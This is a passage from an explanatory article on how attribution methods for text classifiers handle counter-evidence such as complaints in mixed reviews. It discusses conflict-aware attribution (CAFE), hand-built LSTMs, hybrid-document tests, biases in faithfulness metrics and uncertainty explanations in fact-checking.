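| The classifier ignores it | 0 | 0 |
| It cancels "moving" inside the network | −0.9 | 0 |
| Praise outweighs it, but the log-odds can't exceed 3.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The last row describes a classifier with the original weights and a cap on its output. The cap hides the effect of the complaint as long as the praise is present, so step 2 alone would suggest that the classifier ignores "dull". Steps 3 and 4 alone would miss the cancellation, because without "moving" there is nothing for "dull" to cancel. A user therefore needs both comparisons.

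Attributions can help the user choose the passages in steps 2 and 3, but the user should also read the text and include complaints with scores near zero. The user should first remove all the complaints together, since one may make another redundant. If this changes the output, the user can then test them separately. The same applies to the praise, since any that remains may keep the output near its limit.

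Removing several adjectives leaves a strange sentence, but neutral replacements keep the grammar intact, as in "The acting is improvised and the score is orchestral, but the plot is dull". A user can compare this with a version in which the plot is "fictional". Since "improvised" and "fictional" may have small weights too, it is better to try several replacements and see how much the result varies. With more than two classes, the user must compare the same class with the same rival in all four runs, even if the prediction changes.

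If both effects are zero, the classifier ignored the complaint in these versions of the text. It might still respond to the same words in another review.

### Conflicts between neurons' inputs

The cancelling neuron comes from *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In their example, it predicts the risk of a heart attack from chest pain, which raises the risk, and pain that gets worse with breathing, which lowers it.

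They define conflict in terms of removing features. A group of features C counteracts another group D if

(f(x) − f(x without C)) / (f(x without C) − f(x without C and D)) < 0

The denominator is the change D makes by itself, and the numerator is the further change from adding C. A negative ratio means that C reverses at least part of D's effect. For the neuron above, "dull" counteracts "moving", with a ratio of −0.9/0.9 = −1. "Moving" doesn't counteract "dull", because "dull" alone leaves the output at 0, so there is no effect to reverse. Two groups are in conflict if either counteracts the other.

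To measure the size of a conflict, Dejl and colleagues take the smaller of the two changes in each order, then the larger of those two values. This handles saturation well. In the original classifier, adding the praise first raises the probability by 0.493, and "dull" then lowers it by 0.023. In the other order, "dull" lowers the probability by 0.318, and the praise then raises it by 0.788. The smaller changes are 0.023 and 0.318, so the conflict measures 0.318. A measure based only on deleting "dull" would miss most of it.

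An attribution method underreports a conflict if the score it gives the counteracted features is smaller than the conflict. By this standard, even the Shapley value of 0.45 for "moving" is too small, since the conflict is 0.9. The standard is strict, because "moving" has no effect when it comes after "dull", but it exposes the failure of gradient methods, which give both words zero.

Dejl and colleagues propose a method called CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations) that keeps positive and negative contributions separate on their way through the network:

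1. At the input, split each feature's difference from the baseline into a positive and a negative part.
2. At each linear layer, multiply these parts by the weights. A negative weight turns a positive contribution into a negative one, and the reverse.
3. At each activation function, such as ReLU, mix two estimates of what passes through. One includes only the visible effect of the combined input, while the other adds effects that cancelled out.
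4. Work backwards from the output to divide the positive and negative totals among the features.

A constant c between 0 and 1 controls the mixture in step 3. For the cancelling neuron, c = 0 gives both words zero, as integrated gradients does. With c = 1, "moving" gets 0.9 and "dull" gets −0.9. With c = 0.5, the scores are 0.45 and −0.45, which happen to equal the Shapley values. Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE satisfies completeness for every c, and they recommend 0.5 for users with no particular preference. CAFE takes about as long to run as other gradient-based methods.

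With c = 1, CAFE was the most accurate method on artificial data with known conflicts. On seven real datasets, c = 0.5 generally did better, which Dejl and colleagues explain by saying that conflicts there are more complex and harder to score precisely. They measured infidelity, the average squared difference between the output change predicted from the attributions and the actual change. When the inputs to a home equity loan model were changed by larger amounts, infidelity was 30.2 for CAFE, 31.8 for sampled Shapley values and 36.3 for integrated gradients. Sampled Shapley values did better on a forest-cover dataset, and CAFE and integrated gradients tied on a German credit dataset.

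Dejl and colleagues also estimate that, on average, 49 per cent of neurons in plain fully connected networks and 30 per cent in transformers designed for tables take part in conflicts that gradient methods neglect. They counted inactive neurons with non-zero inputs. This may overstate the problem, since a neuron can also be inactive because all its inputs push it down, in which case there is no conflict. The percentages also don't measure how much each conflict matters to the final prediction.

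The attribution tests used tables, not text, and a further experiment used pictures of two digits, one above the other. In training, both digits indicated the same label. Replacing the lower digit with a random one lowered the network's highest logit about as much as replacing it with a picture of clothing, but CAFE's conflict score tended to rise only for the mismatched digits. The score could therefore help separate contradictory evidence from missing evidence, which confidence alone doesn't do.

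Another problem with applying CAFE to text is that the numbers in one word's embedding can conflict. In the two-number embeddings used earlier, "but" has the values 0.5 and 1, and the classifier multiplies them by 1 and −0.5. CAFE would report 0.5 for the prediction and 0.5 against it, although the word contributes nothing in total. These scores describe the model's arithmetic correctly, but a reader might take them to mean that "but" is both praise and complaint. Combining the numbers for each word before separating positive from negative would avoid this, but it would also hide any real conflict within the word.

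### Networks built by hand to count evidence

Text experiments can also have known answers, as in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020), which sets the weights of several LSTMs by hand instead of training them. In one task, the network reads a string of a's and b's and decides whether there are more a's. A counter goes up by a fixed amount for each a and down by the same amount for each b. The string is a simple model of a text with mixed signals, since each b counts as strongly against a majority of a's as each a counts for it.

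Gradient × input and integrated gradients correctly gave a's and b's scores of equal size and opposite sign. Leave-one-out got the signs right but gave smaller scores to whichever letter was less common. With five a's and one b, the b's score is only 42 per cent as large as an a's. Hao explained a logit rather than a probability, but this did not prevent the problem, because the network applies tanh to its counter, and tanh levels off much as the sigmoid does.

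A method that added up the slopes gave zero everywhere, since the slopes for the two letters are exact opposites. Layer-wise relevance propagation failed differently. It gave zero to any opening stretch with as many a's as b's, because the counter is then back at zero and has no share of the output to pass back. In "aabbb", only the last b got a nonzero score. In a review, this would be like highlighting the last complaint and leaving out the two compliments and two complaints before it.

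Small changes to the network altered how often this failure occurred but not the network's accuracy. Hao varied how close the LSTM's gates were to fully open and tested 1,000 strings, each with a balanced opening stretch. The balanced stretches got no score in 22 per cent of the strings at one setting and in 99.8 per cent at another, although both networks classified every string correctly.

The test also shows why explaining a single logit is risky. The network compares a logit for "more a's" with a fixed logit for the other answer. If it predicts the other answer, explaining that answer's logit gives every letter an attribution of zero, because the logit doesn't depend on the text. Explaining the difference between the two logits would show the evidence on both sides.

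Saturation also caused problems in a task where the network had to detect whether a string contained certain pairs of letters, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. As Hao increased the saturation, gradient × input eventually gave every letter a score of zero. Integrated gradients still produced scores, but these differed across three networks whose counters moved by almost the same amount and whose classifications were identical.

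Hao then removed the highest-scoring letters one at a time until no such pair was left. With integrated gradients, this meant removing 47.5 per cent of the string on average, close to the minimum of 42.7 per cent. For another network that solved the same task by storing a state instead of counting, the figure was 94.9 per cent, hardly better than removing letters at random. These networks are more saturated than many trained ones, so the failures may be less common in practice. But users rarely know how a trained network counts, and Hao concludes that they should be sceptical of heatmaps.

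### Documents with sentences from different classes

Poerner, Roth and Schütze created mixed texts on a larger scale in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (2018). They shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them in groups of ten, and had a classifier label each hybrid document. An explanation counted as a hit if its highest-scoring word for the predicted class came from a document of that class.

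They used Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, and posts from 20 newsgroups. The table shows the share of hits, with the range over five types of network, all older than BERT. All the methods explained the class's logit:

| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.89 |
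| Leave-one-out | 0.61–0.87 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 0.70–0.92 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 |
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 |

On Yelp, the gradient norm did no better than choosing a word at random. Poerner and colleagues assume this is because the norm can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The norm did almost perfectly in the BERT experiments of Bastings and colleagues, but there a planted cue decided the label and there was little competing evidence. The difference in architecture may also matter, so it would be worth repeating the hybrid test with BERT.

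Deleting seven neighbouring words at a time worked better than leave-one-out, probably because it removes more of the redundant evidence at once. LIMSSE, a variant of LIME, removes even more text. It runs the classifier on 3,000 extracts of one to six neighbouring words and fits a linear model to the results. Such short extracts contain little opposing evidence from elsewhere in the document and little extra support that could saturate the output. But they also can't show how distant parts of a text interact, and LIMSSE did poorly when Poerner and colleagues tested whether methods could find the subject that determines the form of a later verb.

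The Yelp results also favour explaining the difference between logits. For all five networks, gradient × input did better when it explained the probability than when it explained the class's own logit, for example 0.95 instead of 0.86. Explaining the log-odds, which is the difference between the two logits, would have done as well as explaining the probability, because both give the same ranking here. Poerner and colleagues suggest that a two-class network has little need to keep the evidence for each class in its own logit.

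A positive review can contain negative sentences, so a sentence's source doesn't always show which class it supports. A more important limitation for counter-evidence is that the test checks only the top supporting word, so a method could get every hit and still give all the complaints a score of zero. A stricter version could also check whether the word with the most negative score comes from a document of another class.

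### Tests that reward one-sided highlights

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual measures of faithfulness, actively penalise highlights that include counter-evidence. For the example review:

| Words highlighted | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| superb, moving | 0.788 | −0.023 |
| superb, moving, dull | 0.471 | 0 |
| dull | −0.023 | 0.788 |
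| but | 0 | 0.471 |

Adding "dull" to a highlight of the two words of praise worsens its score on both measures, even though the classifier uses exactly those three words. A highlight of only "but" scores better on both measures than a highlight of only "dull", even though the classifier ignores "but".

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses versions of the measures that treat negative values as zero. The highlight with only praise then loses its sufficiency bonus and ties with the complete highlight on that measure, but it still scores higher on comprehensiveness. A search for highlights that maximise these measures will therefore tend to leave out complaints.

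Infidelity, the measure used to test CAFE, doesn't have this bias because it uses the signs and sizes of the scores. If an explanation of the log-odds gives "superb" a score of 3, "moving" 2 and "dull" 0, it mispredicts the change in log-odds by 1.5 whenever the test removes "dull". If the test removes each word half the time, the infidelity is 1.125, compared with 0 for the true weights.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of criterion should depend on how readers interpret the explanation. Sufficiency suits a highlight that readers understand as "these words were enough for the prediction". If readers expect evidence on both sides, a test also needs to check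 negative scores.

Poerner and colleagues describe a test by Arras and colleagues that deletes words from wrongly classified documents, starting with the lowest-scoring, and measures how quickly accuracy improves. An explanation does well if it identifies the words that count against the correct answer.

### Putting the conflict into words

A user may want a sentence about the disagreement instead of a list of scores. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, present CLUE, which explains why a language model is uncertain about a claim given two pieces of evidence. It works in four steps:

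1. Compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when the three are equal.
2. Use the model's attention weights to find pairs of related spans, either between the claim and a piece of evidence or between the two pieces of evidence.
3. Have a language model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
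4. Put the three most important pairs into a prompt that asks the original model to explain its uncertainty.

One version of CLUE also alters the model's attention so that it concentrates on the selected spans while it writes.

To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random adjectives or adverbs into the input. They checked whether the explanations mentioned the inserted words more often when those words had a larger effect on the entropy. The correlation was between −0.13 and −0.03 for ordinary prompting, and between 0.005 and 0.102 for the two versions of CLUE, which is better but still weak. The explanations also mentioned at most 44 per cent of the span pairs supplied.

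Twelve people ranked one explanation from ordinary prompting and two from CLUE for each of 40 claims. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68 per cent of the time. Random ranking would give about 67 per cent, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. The preference for CLUE was clearer on avoiding redundant information, where one of its explanations came first 76 per cent of the time.

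CLUE would not distinguish a classifier that considers a complaint but gives other evidence more weight from one that ignores the complaint. The entropy is 0.13 for both, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two classes. Attention weights have no sign, and a language model assigns the label "disagreeing" by reading the text, not by measuring how the spans affect the prediction. CLUE could therefore describe a real contradiction in the text that had no influence on the classifier. The four-run comparison could check whether the contradiction affected the prediction before anyone presents it as a reason for uncertainty.

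People may also need the original text more than the explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept a fact-checking system's predictions. Some saw explanations of its uncertainty, some saw explanations of its verdict, and the rest saw only its prediction and certainty. Participants in every group found the underlying evidence most useful. This is a good reason for a review classifier to show complaints in their full sentences, alongside any score.

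### Few recent tests use mixed reviews

Mixed texts are still difficult for language models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports that the models' labels matched human labels for 92 to 95 per cent of film-review excerpts. Most of the disagreements involved texts with both positive and negative aspects. A person had labelled "light, cute and forgettable" positive, but two models labelled it negative, with the explanation that "forgettable" outweighed the mild praise. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how the models weighed the words.

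Words that contradict a label can affect a language model's accuracy. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used a linear classifier to find words for and against a label, then removed some of them from news stories before DeepSeek-R1 classified the stories. Accuracy was 87.7 per cent with contradicting words removed, 85.4 per cent with randomly chosen words removed and 84.8 per cent with supporting words removed. But the linear classifier's prediction determined which words counted as contradicting, so removing them also gave DeepSeek-R1 some information about that prediction.

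Patil also found that DeepSeek-R1's written explanations mentioned more contradicting words when its predictions were wrong. These words came from the linear classifier, so the result doesn't show which ones DeepSeek-R1 used.

Tests with a known answer tend to avoid mixed sentiment. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) deletes the sentiment word from sentences with exactly one. It excludes sentences with two because the remaining word would still carry sentiment. The exclusion avoids this confound, but it also leaves out the texts in which evidence against the prediction matters.

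The closest recent work is *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which includes cases where a model receives two passages that both contradict what it learned in training. If the model takes the answer "Cleveland" from one passage, a highlight should mark that passage and not "Philadelphia" in the other. This tests whether an explanation identifies the passage the model used, but not whether it shows how much the other passage reduced the model's confidence.

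No recent test seems to check attributions for mixed-sentiment reviews against a known answer. Researchers could build one by planting two artificial tokens in the training data. Reviews with only the first token would always be positive, reviews with only the second would always be negative, and reviews with both would usually be positive. After training, the four-run comparison would show whether the second token still lowered the log-odds when both were present. If it did, an attribution method should give it a negative score, even when the classifier is almost certain that the review is positive.
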